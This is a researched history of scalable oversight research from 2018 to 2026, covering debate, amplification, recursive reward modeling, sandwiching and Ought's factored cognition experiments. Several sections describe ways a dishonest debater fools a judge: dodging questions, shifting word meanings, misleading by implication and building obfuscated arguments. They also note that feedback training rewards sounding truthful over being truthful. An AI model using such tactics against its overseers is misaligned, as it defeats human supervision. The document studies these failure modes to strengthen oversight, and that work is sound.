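# Teams and institutions behind scalable oversight research, 2018 to 2026

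## What scalable oversight is, and the question about its pace

Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves. Most of its methods use AI systems to help with the checking. The term dates from 2016, when Dario Amodei and colleagues used it for the problem of training AI systems well with limited human attention. It has since come to cover a harder problem, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. The two best-known proposals, debate and amplification, came from the AI company OpenAI in 2018. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, added recursive reward modeling the same year.

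### Where human feedback stops working

Developers shape today's chat assistants largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare outputs and say which is better. Developers train a reward model to predict those judgments, then train the assistant to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The people giving feedback need to recognize good work, but they don't need to be able to do it themselves. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot doing a backflip. A person may have no idea how to control the robot's joints but can still see whether the flip succeeded.

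Suppose an AI system has written 20,000 lines of software for booking a hospital's operating rooms, and an administrator who cannot program has to approve it. Everything looks fine when she clicks through the screens, but the program doesn't account for the spring clock change. On the night when the clocks jump from 2:00 to 3:00 a.m., a two-hour operation that starts at 1:30 ends at 4:30. The program calculates that it ends at 3:30 and gives the room to the next patient an hour too early.

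Her approval measures how the program looks after an afternoon of clicking. If developers train on approvals like hers, they reward programs that look right to administrators. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when annotators cannot tell true answers from false ones, RLHF teaches a question-answering model to sound truthful rather than to be truthful. Harder training can make this worse, because it pushes the system further toward whatever the annotators like.

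The hospital could hire a programmer to check 20,000 lines, but hiring an expert may not always be enough. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) list machine code among the things people struggle to evaluate directly, along with folded proteins and the effects of a new gene on an ecosystem. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI now writes 75% or more of their new code. They argue that the volume of code threatens to overwhelm human review long before the code gets too hard for experts. Professional programmers are already moving toward the hospital administrator's position. The paper quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

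### Three ways to check the program

Debate is a game between two AI systems in front of a less able judge. Irving and colleagues set it out in five steps, which in the hospital would go like this:

1. The administrator asks both systems whether the program is safe to install.
2. Each system commits to an answer. One answers yes and the other no.
3. They take turns making short statements. The critic claims that the program frees operating rooms too early when the clocks change. The defender replies that the program corrects for this. The critic points to the single line that calculates when an operation ends.
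4. The administrator decides which system told her the most true and useful things.
5. One side's gain is the other's loss, and developers train both systems to win.

By the third step the dispute has shrunk from 20,000 lines to one, and the administrator can settle it herself by entering a two-hour operation for that night and checking when the room comes free. She sees only one path through the tree of all possible arguments. If both debaters are strong, that path is good evidence about the whole tree, because either of them would have taken a better line if there were one. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, which it presents as something to test. One known threat to this claim is the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater gives a long argument that both sides know is wrong somewhere, but neither can find the flaw.

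*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification, or amplification for short. The human calls on several copies of the AI system under training, with no opponent. The administrator splits her question about the program into smaller ones, such as how it decides that a room is free, where it calculates the end of an operation, and whether that calculation is right on every night of the year. The copies answer, she combines their answers into a verdict on the whole program, and developers train the system to give that verdict directly. The process then repeats with the slightly better system.

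In the paper's notation, the human is $H$, the system is $X$, and $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ is the human working with several copies of the system. $X$ learns to reproduce the output of $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$, and as $X$ improves, so does that output. At the start $X$ answers at random and the administrator is effectively working alone, so $X$ first learns the easy answers she can give unaided. If all goes well, $X$ ends up approximating an enormous team of copies of her, each handling a small piece. She never has to read the whole program, but she does need to know what to ask. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently capable $X$ might eventually propose the subquestions as well. The method assumes that people can divide hard reasoning into small pieces that each need little context, a hypothesis known as factored cognition, which the nonprofit Ought set out to test.

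In recursive reward modeling, developers train a series of agents in which agent $A_{k-1}$ helps the user evaluate agent $A_k$. They train the first agent, $A_1$, with ordinary human feedback on a job the administrator can judge, such as explaining in plain words what one screen of the program does. With those explanations she can judge a second agent, which looks for bookings that make the program fail. With the failure reports she can judge a third, which writes the software. The scheme requires that evaluation be easier than production, that each helper's job be simpler than the job it helps to evaluate, and that the checks cover everything that matters. If no helper looks at the calendar, the clock error gets through, and Leike and colleagues warn that training can push any neglected aspect of the work in an arbitrary direction. They leave open whether small mistakes in earlier agents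 grow into large ones in later agents.

The family resemblance is strong. Irving (2019), in *Safety at OpenAI*, a set of lecture slides, puts all three under the phrase "AIs help supervise AIs" and calls them closely related. Leike and colleagues describe their own method as an instance of amplification that uses reward modeling in place of imitation. A little logic shows what the methods gain over plain feedback. Write $H(x)$ for the administrator's approval of program $x$. Ordinary feedback looks for a program she approves of:

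$$\exists x\; H(x)$$

Add an AI system that may raise any objection $y$, and the program has to survive all of them:

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(x, y)$$

Each further round of reply and counter-reply adds another quantifier and, in theory, widens the range of questions the same limited human can settle.

The methods differ most in what answers the small questions. Amplification uses an independent copy with no stake in the verdict, while debate uses a system trained to defend one side.

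### Judge, sandwiching and consultancy

These methods are hard to test because someone has to know the right verdict to check whether the administrator reached it, and the methods are meant for cases where nobody knows it.

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this problem, which she called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task where the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. In the hospital case, several administrators would work with an AI system to decide which of a hundred programs are safe, without help from software engineers. The engineers would then grade the results. Bowman and colleagues insist on keeping the engineers out until the end, because the administrators have to be in the position everyone will be in once there are no experts left to ask. They also allow a cheaper variant that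 replaces the experts with exam questions whose answers are known.

The judge is whoever decides a debate or grades an answer. In some experiments the judge is a person, and in others it is a weaker language model standing in for one. Experimenters usually have to artificially limit what the judge knows. Michael and colleagues at New York University had debaters read a short story, but showed the judge only the passages that the debaters chose to quote.

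To measure whether debate helps a judge answer accurately, researchers usually compare it with consultancy, a baseline the New York group introduced. In consultancy, the judge questions a single consultant, who is randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer with equal odds. Our administrator would talk to one AI system that argues either that the program is safe or that it is not, with no second system to contradict it. Michael and colleagues let the consultant write twice as much per turn as each debater, so that the judge read the same amount in both settings.

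They meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, where one person also faces one unreliable expert. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens it to ordinary use, in which a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. The coin toss that makes the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time is less realistic. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, concede that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline, since an assistant left to itself may be right much more than half the time. An experiment in which debate beats consultancy therefore shows that an opponent helps against an adviser who misleads half the time, but not that debate beats a decent assistant.

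### The groups that did the work

Eight groups did most of this research. The table lists the years each group worked on oversight, which in most cases differ from the years the organization existed.

| Group | Years | Main idea | Leading people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Reflection team | 2018–2021 | Debate and amplification | Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving |
| Ought | 2018–2023 | Factored cognition | Andreas Stuhlmüller |
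| DeepMind | 2018–2026 | Recursive reward modeling; later, debate theory and debates with AI judges | Jan Leike, Geoffrey Irving, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Zachary Kenton |
| OpenAI, alignment team and Superalignment | 2021–2026 | AI critics that point out flaws; training strong models on weaker models' labels | Jan Leike, Ilya Sutskever |
| New York University | 2021–2024 | Debate experiments with human judges | Samuel Bowman, Julian Michael |
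| Anthropic | 2021–2026 | Sandwiching experiments | Samuel Bowman, Jared Kaplan, Jan Leike (from 2024) |
| UK AI Security Institute (a government body) | 2024–2026 | Debate protocols with proofs, meant to support arguments that a system is safe enough to use | Geoffrey Irving, Jacob Pfau |
| Resolution (a nonprofit) | since June 2026 | Many theoretical and experimental projects at once, with heavy use of automated research | Geoffrey Irving, Daniel Murfet |

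Irving appears in four of the eight rows and Leike in three.

### What "slow" means, and four explanations

Measured by published papers and theorems, scalable oversight research has advanced a good deal since 2018. The stricter measure used here is whether a method proposed in 2018 has become a routine part of training frontier models, the most capable systems of their day. As of October 2026, none appears to have done so. Bodkin and colleagues find progress in limited settings but no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production. Laboratories do not publish everything about their training, so undocumented use is possible.

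RLHF is an example of faster progress. Christiano and colleagues published an early version for robots and games in 2017, and by 2023 it was a common way to fine-tune large language models. Some of the same people worked on both RLHF and scalable oversight.

The question is whether one of the 2018 methods would be routine by now if the people who began this work had stayed with it and had more colleagues. If so, turnover or thin staffing explains why none is; otherwise the explanation has to be the difficulty of the problem, or timing and incentives.

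Turnover means that people leave a team, or a company dissolves it, before its line of work is finished. Experiments can be left half-built, and know-how that nobody wrote down can be lost. But researchers can take an idea to a new employer, as Irving has done more than once, so a departure alone does not show that anything was lost.

Staffing is thin when a team is too small to pursue the known subproblems at the same time, even if it keeps every member for eight years. Cotra wrote in 2021 that only a few organizations offered jobs in the kind of work she was proposing, and that this seemed like a big bottleneck. In its launch announcement five years later, Resolution still cites a shortage of experienced researchers who could found new teams. It hopes to reach 40 to 80 full-time equivalents (FTE, one person's full working time) within two years. It also argues that safety research inside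 the AI companies has collapsed into too few research bets, which is a complaint more about how they deploy their staff than about how many they have. Resolution is hiring and raising money, so it has reasons to describe the field as undersupplied, though it may still be right.

The difficulty of the problem would slow progress however many people stayed. Irving suspected in 2019 that debate and amplification can align systems far beyond the judge's level only if the judge is strong enough, and that below that threshold they make no progress or end in disaster. He thought humans were near the threshold, but called the idea mostly an educated guess. If human judges fall below it, extra staff would help only if they found a way to make the judges stronger. Resolution raises another possibility, that honest play is the game's stable outcome in theory but practical training never reaches it.

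*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the original theory's assumption that the honest debater could carry out an exponentially long simulation. That repair took five years, which might equally mean that the mathematics was hard or that hardly anyone was working on it.

The last explanation, timing and incentives, is that the work came too early and too few people needed it. In a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast, *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*, Irving said that language models could not yet hold general debates and described using human debaters instead. Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2022 that oversight techniques were often "both unnecessary and cumbersome" for the systems of the time. When Michael and colleagues tried GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, as a debater, they found no difference between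 debate and consultancy. They suggested that the model might not yet have been good enough at arguing or deceiving, though their prompts may also have been at fault. Cotra expected the step beyond human feedback to attract less commercial interest than human feedback itself. A company has little reason to pay for AI debates about its programs if its customers are satisfied with programs that seem to work.

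These explanations reinforce one another. People have a reason to leave when a problem is hard and they have few results to show, and a company satisfied with RLHF will not hire many to replace them. If only four people in the field work on a subproblem, one resignation removes a quarter of the effort on it. Counting departures therefore does little to show which explanation is right. Projects that stopped while still producing results would be better evidence for turnover, and well-staffed teams that stayed together but still got stuck would be better evidence for difficulty.

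## OpenAI's Reflection team, 2018–2021

In an April 2019 talk, Irving listed OpenAI's four safety teams. Clarity tried to find out how neural networks work internally. Robustness worked on failures that can happen even when developers train for the right objective, such as accidents during training. Foresight studied how networks change as they grow. Reflection asked people questions to learn what they want, and looked for answers that those people would still endorse "after reflection". Its projects included debate and amplification. Christiano had been writing about amplification since about 2016, but the formal papers on both methods were less than a year old. Their support came from mathematical arguments and a few toy experiments.

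### What a quick judge can settle

The argument for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, and give the debaters unlimited computing power. They then ask how hard a question the judge can get right.

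Working alone, the judge can settle the problems in the class P, which are the ones it can solve itself. If an adviser hands it a proposed solution, it can settle the problems in NP, where solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. Anyone can quickly check a finished timetable for clashes, for example, though constructing the timetable may take ages. Each round of objection or reply adds a quantifier, as it did with the hospital program, and takes the judge one level higher. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For every yes-or-no problem in this class there is a polynomial-time judge $H$ such that the answer to a question $q$ is yes exactly when

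$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

Here $x_0$ is the first debater's opening statement, $x_1$ is the reply, and so on. The answer is yes if the debater arguing for yes has an opening that wins against every possible reply.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are in the first million or so numbers, and Bob thinks she is lying. Alice must also say how many are in the lower half, and the judge subtracts to get her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice splits it again, and after twenty rounds they are arguing about a single number. Apart from the subtraction, the judge only has to check whether that number is prime. Doubling the range would add only one round.

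In theory, amplification can also solve any problem in PSPACE if the person can keep splitting questions to polynomial depth. According to Irving, debate with a small fixed number of rounds can settle harder questions than amplification can, because a superhuman opponent can choose its objection from far more possibilities than a person could ask about.

Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. The prime-counting game also depends on Bob knowing which half contains the lie, an assumption that later caused most of the team's difficulties.

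### Pixels and small algorithms

Irving and colleagues ran one experiment with AI debaters, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They first trained a neural network to recognize a digit from six lit pixels picked at random. It was right 59.4% of the time, and a version that saw four pixels was right 48.2% of the time. These networks then judged debates between two AIs that saw the whole image. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The judge's accuracy rose to 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

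To win on an image, the honest debater had to beat all nine possible lies, but the liar had to name a digit at the start and stick to it. When the researchers dropped that commitment rule and counted any wrong guess by the judge as a win for the liar, the honest debater's success rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The honest debater's success therefore depended heavily on commitment, which the team returned to in its experiments with people.

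A search program, rather than trained systems, chose the pixels for both debaters. It played out 10,000 continuations before each move and had full access to the judge. Because neither side could fake a pixel, the experiment shows only that a judge learns more from genuine evidence selected by opponents than from genuine evidence selected at random. It did not test whether a person can follow an argument in English.

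OpenAI researchers built a website where two people argued over whether a photograph hidden from the judge showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could reveal a single pixel to the judge. If the honest debater pointed out the cat's green eye, the liar might call it a blade of grass, but then had to explain why there was no green above or below it. In informal games the honest side usually won. But people are poor substitutes for AI systems in these games. If a judge gave each debater fifteen seconds to name as many details as possible, a human liar would struggle to invent them that fast, while an AI system might not.

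The amplification experiments of 2018 also did not use ordinary language. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and used a short program in place of a human to split each question into easier ones. The system learned to solve the problems about as well as systems trained directly on the correct answers. This was encouraging for the training method, but the researchers had chosen problems with a known way to divide them, so the experiments did not show whether people can split up messier questions.

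### People in place of machines

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued that people should play the AI debaters as well as the judge, because language models could not yet hold a real debate. The experiment would then need no machine learning, and researchers could find out whether human judges are good enough before the technology arrives. Irving and Askell wanted to know whether some people judge better than others, whether that skill carries over from one subject to another, and whether training improves it. They thought full-scale alignment work might need thousands or tens of thousands of people.

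Good test questions for debate experiments are hard to find. The experimenters must know the right answer, the judge must not, and a wrong answer has to sound plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge. The full argument has to be too long to write out, because otherwise there is no need for a debate. The judge must also be able to check at least a few facts, since a debate about how a coin landed, for example, is no use to a judge who never sees the coin.

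Irving and Askell also report on a few informal debates between experts at OpenAI, in which Christiano took part. One was about whether random numbers let computers solve more problems quickly. The layperson in the room picked the liar because of a misunderstanding of the question that the honest debater never noticed. In a later debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve a certain type of logic problem, the judge could ask questions throughout. Every judge identified the honest debater, including several who only read the transcript. Irving and Askell warn readers not to treat these debates as real data.

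When Irving and Askell announced the paper on OpenAI's website, they said the company was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists for it.

### The physics debates

In the second half of 2019, a group within the team called Reflection-Humans put the idea into practice. Its main researchers were Elizabeth Barnes, Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving, and contractors joined them in the debates. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, appeared by February 2020 and describes how the work went.

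The group took most of its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that test understanding and need little mathematics. In a typical one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts, and the reader has to work out what happens to the water level. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. One debater defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one.

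At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, read the transcripts and judged. The researchers planned to compare the results with how well judges did before reading anything and after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. The second baseline is close to what the New York group later called consultancy. The workers rushed, so the researchers replaced them with smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spend about an hour, but the debates still didn't work reliably.

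The group gave up on statistical comparisons and instead aimed for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, in ten minutes at most, and for everyone involved to feel that lying was a losing strategy. The group would run debates, find out how the liar was winning, change the rules and try again. This was faster, but the findings therefore rest mainly on the researchers' judgment of what they saw. Barnes later said on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for this work.

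She also explained why they studied debate when she and Christiano mostly expected real systems to use something more like amplification. They believed the two methods share the same basic limits, and debate is much easier to stage. A debate takes three people, while an amplification tree with thirty questions takes thirty, because each question must go to someone who doesn't know what the others are working on. She thought Irving took the prospect of using debate itself more seriously.

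Dishonest debaters first tried avoiding questions. When an honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, the dishonest one pretended not to understand and asked a different question. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered, so the group divided the debate into structured rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote an argument of two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters, and then objected to parts of each other's argument. Each could concede an objection or contest it. The next round covered only one contested objection. Whoever won the last round won the debate, so a dishonest debater couldn't make up for a bad claim with a good argument elsewhere.

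Once the rules forced liars to defend one claim at a time, they began to use ambiguous words and shift their meaning. The group illustrates this with a liar who says that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). He could argue that there are three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If "between" includes 5, both counts are right, but he has counted 5 twice. If it doesn't, the second count is wrong. He waits to see which error his opponent attacks, then says he meant the other sense of "between". The same happened in the physics debates with "the iceberg", which could mean the ice with or without the air inside it.

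Barnes's first idea was to make debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but there were far too many. The solution came out of a conversation with Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy isn't told which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose the meaning that best defends that part. If it always answers the same way, the honest debater attacks whichever part that answer makes false. If its answers vary, they show the judge the contradiction. The group called this cross-examination. In theory, it extends the problems debate can handle from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long.

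Because human debaters can't be copied, Barnes and colleagues suggested rewinding the debate whenever an answer surprised the opponent, which requires good faith from both sides. Another version used teams of two. One partner left the room and later answered the question without knowing what had happened since, and the other team won if it could tell the two partners' answers apart. A reader pointed out that a losing team could challenge and guess, and would be right half the time. The researchers had a deeper worry about AI debaters. They suspected that the game has no stable solution, because the rules reward a system for being unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of itself, while agreeing with its other copies.

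Some dishonest debaters misled by implication, making only true claims but arranging them to suggest the wrong answer. The honest debater had to attack a single claim, and each was true on its own. The remedy was to add a question to every round about which answer the claims support when taken together, which the honest debater could choose to argue about instead.

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano describe how later versions fixed several smaller problems. A liar could stall by returning to the same pointless question, so debaters now had to give up a few points to choose the next topic. An honest debater who knew where the mistake was would win those points back, while a liar with nothing to find would lose them. Win-or-lose scoring also rewarded overconfidence. If something is 98% likely and a liar says 99.99%, the liar looks better 98% of the time, so the new rules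 scored the accuracy of the probabilities instead. The researchers also accepted as judges only people who got five out of five reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong.

### Arguments too big to check

None of these rules helped with a problem Irving had already raised in his talk. In his example, Alice says there are no black swans, because Bob would have found one. Bob says he can't find one but there may be some anyway. His failure is good evidence only if he is very good at finding swans, and the judge can't tell whether he is. Irving went through several partial remedies and ended with a slide that read "Something else?"

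Barnes ran into the problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. As the liar, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one jet would go farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong because it seemed to allow a perpetual motion machine, but she couldn't say which step of the argument had failed.

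In 2020 Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could often build such arguments on purpose, and they named this the obfuscated arguments problem. In their example, the debaters disagree about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. RSA-2048 is a number more than 600 digits long, the product of two large primes that nobody has published.

The honest debater uses a standard test to show that RSA-2048 is not prime, and gives a proof that the test works. The liar picks some number $X$ and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which, because that would amount to factoring the number. When the honest debater guesses a range, the liar splits it in two and makes the same claims about the halves. Twenty rounds of splitting every range would give about a million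 small ranges, at most two of which contain a factor, so almost any range the judge checks will support the liar.

The liar can also make the same complaint, saying that the proof behind the honest debater's test contains a mistake that she can't find, so the judge hears the same thing from both sides. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat debate, since an honest debater could probably convince the judge that checking a proof is much easier than factoring a huge number. The judge had no such clue in their physics arguments.

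The general recipe is simple. Suppose a liar has to defend a false conclusion $F$. She picks a statement $A$ that is about as likely to be true as false, and that neither debater can check. Then she claims both

$$A \qquad \text{and} \qquad A \Rightarrow F$$

where the arrow means "if the first is true, so is the second". Together the two claims imply $F$, so one of them must be false. Which one depends on $A$, and neither debater knows whether $A$ is true. She then defends each claim with two more. For $A$, she picks another uncertain statement $B$ and claims $B \Rightarrow A$ and $(B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$. After $k$ rounds she has $2^k$ small claims, and exactly one is false. With ten rounds that makes 1,024 claims, so a judge who checks one at random has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the flaw.

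In a physics debate, the liar does this less formally, with steps that sound like the ones an honest person would take. Honest arguments can be just as long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of one and already had about thirty steps. To reach the right verdict, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. An experienced physicist may sense that the liar's approach is odd, but if that sense comes from having solved hundreds of similar problems, she may have no argument that a layperson can check.

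Barnes and Christiano believed that this might be "an important quantitative limitation for both IDA and Debate" (IDA is another name for amplification). They still thought debate might verify arguments too long for a person to check unaided. But those arguments might have to be small compared with the computation used to train the system, or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believed that many important decisions are not supported by arguments of this kind.

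The PSPACE and NEXP results assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, the judge can trust only the answers to problems in MA, a much smaller class in which one party writes out a whole proof and a checker with access to random numbers reads it. A reader of the post suggested having both debaters write out their full arguments before they start. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write out, and in those cases there is little need for a debate.

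In amplification, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a set of subquestions that includes some the system can't answer. The final answer may then be wrong, and nobody can tell without working through the whole tree of subquestions. In the discussion under the post, someone promised a separate article about this, but a reader who later looked for it couldn't find it.

Theorists at DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute have since proposed ways around the problem.

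### Why the experiments stopped, and who left

The human debates ended because Barnes and Christiano thought the remaining problem was better suited to theory or machine learning experiments. Debate checks knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning, but a model also acquires knowledge from patterns in millions of examples. The two had begun working on a method for that second kind of knowledge, which they called learning the prior and later imitative generalization.

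Barnes explained imitative generalization to Filan using the example of a network trained on dog pictures. If every husky in the training pictures stands in snow, the network may learn to recognize snow instead of huskies. Imitative generalization would search for written instructions that help people label the training pictures correctly and that also seem reasonable to those people. "Look for a fluffy dog like a wolf" meets both conditions, but "look for snow" would not seem reasonable. People then use the instructions to label new pictures, and the network learns from their labels. She said nobody had a version that seemed likely to work in practice.

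By the time of that interview, in April 2021, she had stopped working on debate. She said the team moved on because it had looked at enough obfuscated arguments to be convinced, but she called the finding "really not very solid". No one had systematically tested whether people can tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones. She had also more or less given up on some of the mathematical proofs and thought someone with the right background could do them much better.

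The group had shrunk by then. Four main researchers worked on the 2019 debates, but the December 2020 post lists two, Barnes and Christiano, with substantial help from others. Irving, who had moved to DeepMind, is among the people they thank for comments. Ouyang stayed at OpenAI and became first author of its 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback. Amodei left at the end of 2020 and later co-founded Anthropic. By April 2021 Christiano had also left and was starting his own research organization, which became the Alignment Research Center. Barnes was still at OpenAI, doing what she called miscellaneous safety strategy work, and wasn't sure what she would do next.

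Neither the post nor the interview gives a reason for any of these departures, so their effect on the work has to be inferred. Irving's move did not stop the debates, since Christiano and Barnes produced their most important result without him. Christiano left only after he and Barnes had decided that more human debates would not help, which suggests that the debates ended because the problem was difficult rather than because people left. However, a result that its own discoverer considered shaky needed checking, and by April 2021 Irving and Christiano had left OpenAI and Barnes was working on other things.

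OpenAI's priorities may also have mattered. In October 2020 Christiano advertised for engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3, the company's new language model. Ordinary human feedback could still improve that model a great deal, so the people who remained had more immediately useful work to do than debate experiments.

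## Ought and the factored cognition experiments, 2018–2023

Barnes and her colleagues at OpenAI staged debates partly because amplification needs many people. Ought, a small nonprofit led by the cognitive scientist Andreas Stuhlmüller, ran the more expensive amplification experiment. Christiano sat on Ought's board and donated to it.

Ought wanted to know whether people who each see only a small part of a problem can solve it together. Its *Factored Cognition* explains the idea with a thought experiment. You have fifteen minutes to answer a question about a field of physics you have never heard of, which is too little time to learn the subject. But you can give a hundred tasks to fast copies of yourself, each of which also has fifteen minutes and a hundred copies of its own. The problem is to work out which questions you could answer with this help and which you still couldn't.

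In a May 2018 talk for Ought, Stuhlmüller pointed out that such a tree of helpers can in principle run any computer program, but he questioned whether people who see only fragments could come up with the right program. His hardest example was a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A student who reaches it has built up a feel for the subject by solving many easier problems. Nobody in the tree has time to do that, so the helpers would have to write that feel down as explicit steps, and he wasn't sure how.

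People could stand in for language models in Ought's experiments, as they did in OpenAI's debates, because amplification starts from what a person does with little time and little information. Ought also checked how far off automation was, using a system built on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The system broke questions into parts and correctly answered about 30% of a web-search set, which included questions such as which of the schools Ernest Rutherford attended was founded last (Ought, 2019). On estimation questions, such as how much all the world's beards weigh, the model's steps matched the human ones 15% of the time.

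### Reading tests and relay programming

In late 2018 Ought ran seven one-hour sessions on Mosaic, its web app for splitting questions into trees. Each had seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations. In most sessions they worked on SAT reading comprehension questions, usually with 90 seconds for each piece of work. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. The time limit also made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting how many characters they could read and write instead.

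Ought (2018) judged factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". Its participants could probably learn to solve SAT questions reliably, but Ought doubted that its sessions had reached the central difficulty of the problem.

The second experiment, Relay, followed a suggestion by Buck Shlegeris. Programmers took turns at mathematical programming puzzles from the website Project Euler. One puzzle is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each programmer had ten minutes, then left notes and code for the next. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans report that 103 volunteers worked a total of 48 hours, starting 40 problems and solving four.

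The relays solved four of forty problems, but they averaged only about 70 minutes per problem, based on Ought's earlier count of 281 ten-minute turns. The organizers thought a single player would need 20 to 90 minutes and expected a relay to be much slower, so many relays stopped before they had a fair chance of solving the problem. Too few turns is a weaker explanation for the failure of the longest relay, which had 41 players. A one-line bug remained at the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes.

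One player recalled opening ten-page documents that took a whole turn to read. Players made progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that the next player could do without understanding the rest. Factored cognition needs such jobs, but the rules didn't require players to divide the problem into them. Goldhaber said he couldn't tell whether the puzzles, the teams or the software were to blame, and that there wasn't much to conclude about the larger question.

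### Checking experts a few hundred characters at a time

In March 2019 Ought switched from having people split up a task to having them split up the checking of answers, which it called factored evaluation. A capable system could then produce answers by any method, and people would only have to check them. Another reason for the change was that interesting tasks had turned out to need enormous trees of subtasks.

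In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music review on the website Pitchfork said about an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer and the other tried to convince the judge of a wrong one, but neither could fake a quotation. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each went to a new judge, who again had to choose between an honest and a dishonest reply.

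By October Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. One tree ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people, and never produced an answer. Ought then had the two experts agree to explore a single path and concede the rest, which made the game similar to debate. Ought had also hoped that participants would discover good questioning strategies by playing, but most of the strategies they found were tailored to Pitchfork reviews. It concluded that a few people with a background in probability and logic needed to work on strategies full-time.

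The last experiment, described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), was simpler. Ought staff wrote claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews, such as that a film "takes a progressive stance on gender relations". They supported each claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Participants saw one step each and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the combined estimate for any step fell below a threshold, the whole claim counted as false.

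Ought analyzed 49 claims, 24 of them true, using 2,722 judgments. People who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full two-level arguments and the most favorable settings, the method classified 69% of the claims correctly, and only one of the eleven claims it accepted was false. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the data. Other reasonable settings gave 59% and 55%, and calling every claim false would have been right 51% of the time.

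Factored cognition predicts that deeper trees should do better. One-level arguments scored 65% at their own best settings, and Ought couldn't tell whether the second level had helped. The rule that one bad step sinks a claim also gets harsher as trees grow. Suppose judges correctly approve each sound step with probability $p$, independently of one another. A true claim with $n$ steps then survives with probability

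$$p^n$$

If each step independently has a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that every step is correct is 81% for four steps and less than 1% for a hundred. EleutherAI, a research group that later tried factored cognition on arithmetic with GPT-3, found that mistakes increased with depth. Ought had several people judge each step to reduce such errors, but their judgments of the same step varied widely.

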